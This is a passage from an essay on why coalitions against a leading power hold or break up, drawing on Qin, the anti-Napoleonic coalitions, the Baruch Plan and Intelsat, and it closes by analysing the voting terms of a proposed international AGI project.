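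Qin also used deception and bribery to break up alliances. In 312 BC it faced an alliance of Qi and Chu, both stronger than Qin. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to leave the alliance, but handed over only 6 after Chu left. Chu attacked in anger, with little planning, and lost 600 *li* of its own territory while Qi looked on. In 247 BC an alliance under a single general, from Wei, drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

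Zhao's case shows how a private deal with Qin could look sensible at the time. In 279 BC Zhao agreed to stay at peace while Qin invaded Chu, which lost the western half of its territory. Qin then attacked Zhao in 262, bribed officials to remove its capable commander, and inflicted a crushing defeat in 260. By 257 Qin held about half the land in the system. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through the last decades of the contest, saw no good option left. In his view, a state that joined Qin would give up land until it had none, while one that joined the vertical alliance would exhaust itself rescuing others about to fall.

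In 236 BC Qin switched from piecemeal gains to rapid conquest, and it paid large bribes to prevent a last alliance against it. Han fell in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

Hui thinks Qin was the unmistakable threat from 284 BC and that unification became more or less inevitable only after 247 BC. The other states therefore had 37 years to act on a threat they knew about. It seems that no amount of time would have been enough for them to form a lasting coalition. More time does not help much if enough members expect to gain from separate deals.

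### Why the early coalitions against France broke up

Five coalitions fought France between 1792 and 1809. The first, and the second at its start, fought the revolutionary governments that ruled before Napoleon took power in late 1799. In all five, at least one member made a separate peace with France.

| War | Who left or stayed out |
|---|---|
| 1792–97 | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
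| 1798–1802 | Russia withdrew after quarrels with Austria; Austria made peace in 1801, Britain in 1802 |
| 1805 | Prussia stayed neutral; Austria made peace after its defeat at Austerlitz |
| 1806–07 | Austria stayed neutral; Russia and Prussia made peace in 1807 |
| 1809 | Prussia stayed out and Russia was France's ally; Austria made peace within months |

Military defeat forced some of these treaties, but rivalry over spoils also did much to weaken the coalitions. In the 1790s Prussia cared at least as much about Poland, which it was dividing up with Russia and Austria, as about France. Austria left the first coalition with Venice as compensation. In early 1806 Prussia accepted Hanover, a possession of the British king, from Napoleon. That summer it learned that he had offered to return Hanover to Britain. Prussia went to war with France in the autumn, while Austria stayed neutral and the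 Russian army was too far away to help. Chu had made much the same mistake with Qin. Hui notes that Napoleon, like Qin, several times set most of Europe against a single isolated enemy.

British money could not hold the coalitions together. In 1794 Britain agreed to pay for some 60,000 Prussian troops but stopped within months because the troops were doing so little, and Prussia made peace the next spring. In 1805 Britain offered £1.25 million a year for every 100,000 soldiers an ally put in the field, or £12.50 per soldier. The subsidy made fighting cheaper but did not compensate a government that expected to lose a province or its capital.

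### The coalition that held

Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with about 600,000 men, half of them from his allies, and lost most of the army. Prussia changed sides early in 1813 and Austria in August, and for the first time all four other great powers were fighting France at once. They agreed that any army facing Napoleon himself would fall back while the others attacked his marshals, so that he could no longer beat them one at a time. He also turned down peace terms that might have drawn Austria away from the coalition.

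In March 1814 the four allies signed the Treaty of Chaumont. Dugdale-Pointon (2001), in *Treaty of Chaumont, 9th March 1814*, describes it as an agreement to fight to the end if Napoleon refused a peace that limited France to its 1792 borders. Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, prints the terms:

- Each power would keep 150,000 men in the field, not counting garrisons.
- None would negotiate separately with France, or sign a peace or truce without the consent of the others.
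- Britain would pay £5 million for 1814, which the other three would share equally in monthly instalments.
- Each could post officers with the others' armies to report home on operations.
- For twenty years, if France attacked one of them, each of the others would send 60,000 men. Britain could pay instead, at £20 a year for each infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman.

Britain was subsidising three armies totalling 450,000 men at about £11 a man, slightly less than it had offered in 1805. Higher payments therefore do not explain why this coalition held. Neither does the ban on a separate peace, because earlier allies had broken similar promises. By the time of Chaumont, Napoleon was losing, so the allies had little to gain from a private deal with him. Paris fell at the end of the same month.

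The allies split soon after the danger from Napoleon passed. In January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with defeated France against Russia and Prussia, their partners at Chaumont, in a dispute over Poland and Saxony. Napoleon's return from exile in March reunited the four, who renewed their commitments and beat him at Waterloo in June. According to Napoleon & Empire's *Second Treaty of Paris*, they then took land and money from France and kept troops in its frontier provinces for a fixed time.

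Some scholars doubt that balancing defeated Napoleon. Hui cites the political scientist John Vasquez, who attributes Napoleon's defeat to overexpansion. She replies that anyone who wants to rule everybody must eventually attack neutrals and partners too, and that what matters is how well they plan those attacks.

In her account, several weaknesses combined to stop France. Its revolutionary methods alarmed everyone at once, whereas Qin had only improved on familiar ones. Napoleon also relied on allies for troops, which left him exposed when they defected and gave him a reason not to destroy their armies. Qin drew its soldiers from its own population and killed defeated troops en masse so that rivals could not recover. Britain could also borrow enough to lure France's allies away.

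This explanation is persuasive, but the order of events partly supports the sceptics. All four powers combined only after Napoleon had lost an army in Russia, so their success is weak evidence that they could have stopped him at full strength.

### How often balancing fails

Two contests cannot establish which outcome is more common. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines the question in systems outside modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the eight case studies at book length, covering Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

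The project counted an action as balancing only if it was meant to check a potential hegemon, a state that might come to dominate most of the system. States could do this by forming alliances, building up their own strength, or copying the leader's methods. A state that joined the strongest power against a local enemy counted as bandwagoning, however much it feared that enemy.

Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome in their cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Outcomes alone would have refuted balance-of-power theory, so they also looked at whether states had at least tried to balance. Eight case studies, two of them on Rome, are too few to estimate how often balancing fails. Systems that ended in an empire may also have left better records, which would make failure look more common than it was. The editors partly address this by checking their claims against a larger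 data set covering most of known international history.

They give several reasons besides free riding why balancing may fail. Governments are often unsure which rising state is the real threat, and blocking one may clear the way for another, as happened with Qi. The leader can buy off members of a coalition or factions within a state. Copying the leader's methods is also hard, because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people inside it, who resist. And a leader that governs its conquests well can use them to pay for further conquests.

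In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz accepted that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it assumed have changed, but he questioned what sort of change would alter international politics so profoundly. He regarded American dominance as unnatural and expected other states to restore a balance eventually. This prediction is hard to refute because it has no date. It also fits China badly, because the Han dynasty rebuilt the empire after the Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC.

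Other defenders narrow the prediction. They expect a rising power's neighbours to balance against it, distant states to leave that work to the neighbours, and very weak states to submit. The last prediction fits Han and Wei, which eventually ceded land to Qin without a fight. But Qin had made them weak, so an exception for weak states drops the prediction of balancing in the cases where a coalition most needs it to hold.

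*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books on the subject, concludes that they give strong reasons not to treat balance as the normal condition of international relations, though a weak version of the theory might survive. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post by the reviewer, explains that this version would keep Waltz's claim that states face pressure to balance, but not his prediction that they will succeed.

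How early a government should act depends partly on which tendency is stronger. *Bandwagoning for Profit* points out that if states usually balance, a prudent power can limit its commitments to places where its core interests are at stake. If they usually join the winner, small local changes can spread through the whole system, and waiting becomes riskier.

### What changes when technology decides the contest

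Of Qin's tactics, divide-and-rule probably carries over best to AI. A leading AI state could offer individual countries cheap access to its models or chips, and those hedging between today's AI blocs might well accept. Once the alliance against it had broken up, the leader could cut them off, much as Qin refused to hand over the land it had promised Chu for breaking with Qi.

Copying the leader may be easier now than it was in ancient China. Qin's rivals needed deep administrative reforms, and most were too weak to carry them out by the time they recognised the threat. A state today could steal the leader's model weights, though that helps only if an intelligence explosion has not put the leader far ahead in the meantime.

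Qin and Napoleon grew stronger partly by conquering their neighbours, and each invasion gave the rest some notice. An AI project could gain a decisive advantage inside its own data centres without attacking anyone, so warning would probably come later. Promises of restraint would also be harder to check, because an outsider may see little of a training run, whereas an officer attached to an allied army can see roughly how many men it has.

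The biggest difference is what happens after a defeat. Austria lost to France and made peace in 1797, 1801, 1805 and 1809, yet it still had an army to bring to the coalition of 1813. Austria kept that army partly because Napoleon wanted its soldiers on his side. A leader with AI systems to fight and administer for it would not need such help, which makes its position closer to Qin's. With a decisive advantage, it could disarm its rivals after their first defeat.

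According to an argument that Kaufman and colleagues cite, new powers, notably Russia and later the United States, also repeatedly entered the European system and restored its balance. A contest that already includes every country has no outside powers left to do this.

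## The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the leading power and the only country with atomic bombs. Unlike Qin and Napoleon, who tried to prevent coalitions, it proposed one. It offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually to give up its bombs.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime research, advised in September 1944 that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on these weapons. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly created in January 1946.

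*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains why governments took such a radical idea seriously. Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger, the war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and many of the scientists who built the bomb campaigned for international control. On the timing condition, people recognized the danger almost immediately.

### Why inspection alone would fail

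Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that had to work out an American position. It appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal. One of them, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, shaped most of the argument in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The consultants started with the obvious scheme, in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check, and concluded unanimously that it offered no prospect of security.

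Most of the steps from uranium ore to a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what the operator intended. The report cites an estimate that 300 inspectors would be needed to guard a single diffusion plant, which separates out the uranium that can explode. They would have to check both people and instruments. They would also need to know as much about the technology as the operators did, because nobody can search for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Yet few good scientists would want a job looking for bad faith. And a nation that suspected others of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

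The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run all the mines and plants that could supply a bomb, and do all research on atomic explosives. A national uranium mine would then be illegal whatever its stated purpose, and opening one would itself be a "red light". The scheme depended on the physical fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium.

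Nations could keep the activities the consultants considered safe, such as research reactors, medical use of radioactive tracers, and some power stations. The power stations would run on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought nobody could turn into a bomb without a large technical effort. Zaidi and Dafoe say denaturing is not technically possible. That is roughly right for plutonium but too strong for uranium, since most power reactors today burn uranium too dilute for a bomb.

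Barnard and colleagues wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. They did not expect the Authority to defend its plants by force. Few coalition designs provide so explicitly for their own collapse, and under this one the members would still have been able to oppose each other afterward. Its weakness was that a country planning a seizure could prepare in secret and start ahead of the rest.

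### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. He also gave Baruch the power to make policy, and soon regretted it. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints, kept the Authority but changed the terms:

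- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect them.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and penalties were in place. The consultants had left the date open.
- The Authority would own or manage only the dangerous activities, and private industry would keep more of the mining and refining.

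Baruch justified the first change by arguing that there would be little time for debate. He estimated that a country seizing one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, and other countries could decide whether to go to war with or without a Security Council veto. The veto did matter politically, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN and it was the Soviet Union's main protection there. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice.

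Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counterproposal on 19 June. It would ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would set penalties under its own laws, and the veto would remain. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that countries kept the agreement.

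Six months of talks followed. On 31 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions amounted to a veto, since the plan was pointless without the Soviet Union. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of the US Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, the official Soviet reason was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The plan had failed by early 1947, though token debate went on into 1948.

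### Which side would give up its advantage first

Under each plan, the other side would go first. The table shows roughly the order the Americans had in mind. The consultants insisted only that control of raw materials come first and left most of the rest of the schedule to negotiation.

| Step | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | What they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Some theoretical knowledge | Very little | Almost nothing about each other's programmes |
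| Survey and control of ores | Its uranium supplies | The secrecy of its deposits, and control of them | Americans learn how much the Soviet Union could build; Soviets learn little about the bombs |
| Authority runs the plants | Its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford | The right to its own plants | Both can see who is producing bomb material |
| Weapons | Its bombs and their design | Nothing further | Soviets must trust that no bombs remain hidden |

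Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could stop after the survey and would have given up very little. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival up to one year of a five-year effort. Barnard and colleagues told their government, to reassure it, that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition. A Soviet reader of the published report could see the same statement as a reason for worry.

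Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan required it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to go ahead. If the deal then failed, the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its mines secret again, whereas the United States could hand over its plants one at a time and take them back.

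The locations of Soviet atomic facilities had military value. Several American generals wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and a 1949 book by the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum threatening to bomb the facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. The American government never adopted the idea. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners had great difficulty finding targets because they knew so little about Soviet facilities. An honest survey would have solved much of that problem. In general, inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may show it where to strike the other, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both governments.

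Gromyko's sequence shifted the risk to the United States. It would have destroyed its bombs within three months, with no effective way to find out whether a secret Soviet programme was continuing. It had also sent most of its army home and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, so it would have lost its counterweight to the Soviet army.

An earlier State Department plan, which the Americans had shown the Soviets in December 1945, allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. A similar arrangement might have narrowed the gap. For example, the Americans could have stopped making new bombs when the survey began. But a treaty limited to atomic weapons left little room for matching concessions, because only the Americans had such weapons. A bargain that also covered conventional forces would have given each government something to give up at every stage,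 but it would have been much harder to negotiate.

### Why the plan failed

The simplest explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused any offer. He committed fully to building one after August 1945, thought he could catch up, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up a bomb of his own. Evidence from Soviet archives fits this but is less definite. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces a collection from Stalin's personal papers that deals mostly with the UN talks in the last three months of 1946. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes from the documents that Stalin and Molotov, his foreign minister, followed the talks carefully without necessarily believing an agreement was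 possible or even desirable.

The American terms are a second explanation. Whatever its motives, *Pravda* reasonably asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the process. Many American officials supported international control only weakly because they thought the atomic monopoly gave them diplomatic power, and by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. One historian thinks Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe give more ordinary motives, such as the wish to reduce the risk if the Soviet Union reneged, and Baruch's wish to be more than a messenger.

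Quarrels over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran had meanwhile destroyed much of the trust between the wartime allies, and the discovery of Soviet atomic spying probably reduced it further. Mistrust makes verification more important, but in 1946 there was almost no way to verify an agreement. The United States could not reliably detect a foreign bomb test, and many of its policymakers were so confident of their lead that they opposed developing the ability.

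Historians generally believe Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. They doubt better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan, and consider instead whether it could have succeeded in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in late 1945 or the two sides had been equally strong. They add that historians have studied the American side far more thoroughly than the Soviet one.

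This reading is persuasive, but it limits what the case can prove. If Stalin would have refused any terms, we can learn little from his refusal about whether another rival would accept fairer ones. The American side is more informative. The United States had every advantage, and good advice that the advantage was temporary, yet it still offered terms that let it keep its bombs until the end of the process.

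### From the Soviet test to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and about when Bush and Conant had predicted. The test surprised most American military planners, and one war plan had assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the precision industry and the good uranium it needed. He had also supported publishing an official account of how the Americans made the bomb, believing the account would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

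The United States had more than 100 nuclear bombs by 1949, and the world had more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain, France and China had all tested their own by 1964.

Governments then settled for less. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, allowed the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 to keep their weapons. Those five promised to negotiate towards disarmament but set no date. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepted the agency's inspections, and kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

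This bargain avoided the sequencing problem of 1946 because neither superpower had to give up anything it already had. Both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, so they could cooperate on that while remaining rivals. But the treaty left the world divided into countries that are allowed to have nuclear weapons and countries that are not, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Nearly every country has joined the treaty, and very few have built a bomb since, so leaving nuclear plants in national hands under inspection was not as hopeless as the consultants thought. But they were right that inspection alone was not enough. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Alliances and export controls have probably helped a good deal to limit the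 spread of nuclear weapons.

### How well the analogy fits AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that AI governance researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, though some have revived the consultants' idea of international control. It cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, instead blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. The sequence of the consultants' plan supports Boudreaux and colleagues, because although the plan would eventually have limited everyone's sovereignty, the Soviet Union would have felt those limits years before the United States gave up its bombs.

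The first part of the analogy is a leader with a temporary monopoly. Epoch AI put the average American lead over China in AI at about seven months, much shorter than the four years the United States had in atomic weapons, and it is a lead in quality rather than a monopoly. A staged handover lasting several years would outlast it. On the other hand, the atomic monopoly never gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. American planners expected that the Soviet army could still overrun much of Europe, so Stalin could refuse the offer and survive, which a country facing a decisive lead in AI might not be able to do.

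The United States was also ahead when it made its offer in 1946, so it could write terms that protected its lead until the last stage. An AI leader would be tempted to do the same. For others to believe its offer, it would probably have to give up something early that it could not easily take back. That is harder if its own officials think the lead will last, as Groves did.

The comparison is least certain for rivals who expect to catch up. Stalin had little reason to accept poor terms when he could have his own bomb in a few years. A government that expects to copy or steal the leader's models within months has similarly little reason to accept them. If it believed an intelligence explosion would put the leader out of reach, it would have more reason to accept but also more reason to attack, and the leader would have less reason to offer anything. The best time for an offer may therefore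 be while both sides are still unsure who will win.

The physical differences make control harder. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and expects weaponised AI to be neither. This is more convincing for running a finished system than for training the most advanced ones, because training requires very large data centres, which verification proposals focus on. But chips are a worse point of control than uranium. Hardly anyone in 1946 needed uranium for ordinary business, so a ban on national mines would have disrupted little business. Private companies own most of the computing power used for AI and sell its services throughout the economy, so the existence of a data centre is not in itself a "red light".

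Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this for nuclear weapons, but it came 22 years after Baruch's speech, by which time the superpowers had come to accept each other's arsenals. They could accept them because more bombs add little to a country's security once it can survive a first strike and still destroy its attacker. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advantage in AI would stop mattering. If no such point exists, governments that fail to agree at first may not get two decades to negotiate something narrower.

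## Intelsat and the plan for a shared AGI project

Eighteen years after Baruch's speech, the United States again led in a strategic technology and offered to share it, this time successfully. In 1964 it and a group of allies founded Intelsat, an international organisation that owned the first global system of communications satellites. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose Intelsat as a precedent for AI in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). MacAskill has since developed a detailed plan along the same lines.

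### Why Washington shared its satellites

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One idea he accepted was a global satellite network, because the country was ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T planned its own network and would probably have finished sooner. But its design needed expensive ground stations and made commercial sense mainly between rich countries, while the government wanted to win over poor ones. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of fifteen, to build a global system with other countries.

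No foreign government had pressed for this. MacAskill and Hadshar say the United States committed to a joint project before consulting its partners or knowing how the project would work. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and could hardly win one by imposing a system on everyone. It also needed other countries to build ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

American officials knew their advantage was temporary. They wrote in the State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) that their bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years. They expected Europeans to demand promises about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat run the first stage. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they couldn't, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

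The United States kept the talks out of the UN because it feared that the Soviets would delay them and that each country would get one vote. It approached the Soviet Union separately. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* describes one meeting at which the Americans explained why the pioneer of the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a much smaller rival system in 1971.

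### Interim terms and what replaced them

The agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after Congress created Comsat. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) records 15 signatories that day, 11 of them with legal effect. The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 prospective members. Each would pay a share of an estimated $200 million and vote in proportion to that share. The United States had 61.0%, fifteen European members had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5%. The UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II of the Agreement establishing Interim* (1964) includes Algeria, Brazil, India and Indonesia among the later members.

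MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1%, which is probably a slip for 61.0%. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, shrinking everyone else's share in proportion. That would reduce 61.0% to 50.6%, close to the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that MacAskill and Hadshar report, but it would reduce 60.1% to below 50%.

The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. On fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, it needed another 12.5 votes, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans. If members could not agree within sixty days, it needed only 8.5 more votes for some of these decisions, which was the combined total of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

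Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965. The system reached every continent in 1969, two years later than the treaty's target but in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States got the kind of system it wanted and a near-monopoly that lasted over a decade. Its allies got satellite service, a return on their investment, and a say in decisions. Within the system, they could also use inventions that Intelsat paid for, free of charge. The treaty excluded inventions connected with launching rockets, so the allies still depended on the United States to put satellites into orbit.

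These terms were explicitly temporary. The members agreed to negotiate permanent ones, with 1970 as the target date. The chairman of the American delegation thought a single conference would be enough, but a participant told the COMSAT History Project that it took 27 months to reach agreement. The interim terms stayed in force until the permanent ones took effect in February 1973. The permanent terms capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from Comsat and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Delay therefore suited the United States, and MacAskill and Hadshar say its negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

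The United States kept its promise, but by then its allies were also becoming harder to keep committed to Intelsat. According to a chapter in NASA's *Beyond the Ionosphere*, President Johnson approved a directive in 1965 against helping other countries build competing satellite systems. When France and West Germany asked for launches in 1968, NASA agreed only on condition that the satellites were experimental. Europeans took this as a refusal to launch commercial ones, and it contributed to their decision in 1973 to build their own rocket, Ariane, which later captured most of the commercial launch market. Another grievance was that by 1972 the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital but received 92% of its spending.

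In a memo in the National Archives, American officials argued that the United States could not satisfy Canadian and European requests for systems outside Intelsat without endangering the whole organisation. Intelsat was privatised in 2001, after years of competition from regional satellites and undersea cables. Its rival SES bought it in 2025, a sale that Space Intel Report attributes to pressure from Starlink.

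This history suggests that allies can agree quickly when one of them is far ahead, but it gives less reason to expect interim terms to work for AGI. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies could accept a weak position for a few years and bargain again from a stronger one. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to agree to such terms if its dominance in AI is growing. A promise to renegotiate would then be subject to the commitment problem.

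They discuss other differences between AGI and satellites. AGI would have far greater military importance, which makes sharing harder. It could create so much wealth that a small fraction would satisfy many countries. The United States also depends on allies for AI chips in a way it never did for satellites, which strengthens the allies' position but may encourage them to hold out for better terms.

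### Earlier designs for a joint laboratory

Before Intelsat was suggested as a model, writers on AI governance usually turned to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the physics laboratory that twelve European states founded in 1954. At CERN each member state has one vote and the results are public. This works well for particle physics because a new measurement of the Higgs boson gives no government a decisive military or commercial advantage. A "CERN for AI" that published its models would give everyone access to their most dangerous capabilities. If it kept the models secret, it would still have to decide who controlled them.

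Other proposals called for a monopoly from the start. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have had a similar monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. MacAskill also considers a UN project, which would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but he thinks it would be less feasible and vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council.

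### What MacAskill proposes

MacAskill calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI". In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he gives specifics so that others can criticise them, though he expects many to be wrong. He wants to limit foreign influence to a few important decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this should make the plan more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

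The project would have nine founders. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group in the hope that China will join later, and invites both Taiwan and China as ordinary members. Ideally, the other democracies would form a group first and then bargain with the United States together.

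The main terms are as follows:

- The project hires one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.
- Members stop frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is a little looser and allows runs above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations if the project approves them and can check that they do not teach the AI to automate AI research.
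- Half the computing power is in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries have access to kill switches for the data centres.
- The project encrypts the model weights and gives each founder a part. Nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agree.
- Non-members that refrain from frontier training and from attacking members are "in good standing". They get cheap but restricted access to the models, AI-related trade, a share of the profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries are shut out of AI-related trade.
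- The arrangement is interim. Permanent terms must follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner.

Voting follows equity, which MacAskill divides like this:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Probably none |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

Half of the 10% goes to countries equally and half according to population. MacAskill does not say whether this share carries votes. Non-members have no obvious way to cast any, because the governing board consists of countries that have put up more than 1% of the investment. That rule could even exclude a founder, since New Zealand would have only about 0.2% if the eight divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies.

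### Which decisions the United States could take alone

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. The United States holds 52% of the total equity, so it can make these decisions alone, and nothing can pass without it. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

How much the first of those tests restrains the United States depends on who buys the remaining equity. Assume that non-voting shares drop out of the count. If countries have bought v of the 23 percentage points on sale, the American share of the votes is

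52/(67 + v)

which is at least two thirds as long as v is no more than 11.

| Who has votes | American share | Extra points needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 77.6% | None |
| Founders, and countries that bought 11 points | 66.7% | None |
| Founders, and countries that bought all 23 points | 57.8% | 8 |
| The same, with votes for countries in good standing | 52.0% | 14.7 |

So at the beginning the United States would have two thirds of the votes by itself. Selling shares to companies would not change this, because companies cannot vote. If non-voting shares stayed in the count instead, the United States would always need another 14.7 points. The other founders have only 15, so until more countries bought in, all eight would probably have to agree. A treaty would have to settle whether non-voting shares count, because that could decide whether the first test restrains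 the United States at all.

The second test gives much better protection. The United States needs five of the other eight founders, so any four can block it. The other Five Eyes members provide only four, so it must also persuade at least one of the chip-supplying countries. But New Zealand's agreement counts for as much as Germany's, and the United States can choose the five founders that are easiest to persuade. It could buy support one government at a time, as Qin did.

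The draft treaty omits this second test and requires only two thirds of the vote share. As written, it would let the United States make every decision alone at first, including amendments to the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight, because the main proposal includes the test, but it removes most of the protection that would give the allies a reason to join.

The draft's list of major decisions covers:

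- which company builds the AI
- the limits on what values and instructions the AI follows
- when to deploy a model or publish its weights
- whether companies may own and sell the technology
- who may join, and which non-members are in good standing
- treaty amendments and enforcement.

The United States would decide everything else, apparently including budgets, hiring and how the project uses unreleased models for its own research. That use could determine how fast an intelligence explosion goes. The allies would have some say over it if the project's safety policy covered internal use, because adopting that policy also takes a two-thirds majority.

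Enforcement is a harder problem. No vote can pass without the United States, so the other eight cannot enforce the treaty against it by voting. They would have to use the kill switches or act outside the project.

### Whether nine allies are a broad coalition

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of humanity. All are rich democracies, nearly all depend on American military protection, and the United States has a permanent majority. By most standards this is an American project with eight partners who have limited vetoes. MacAskill himself calls the group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give anyone outside the United States a meaningful say.

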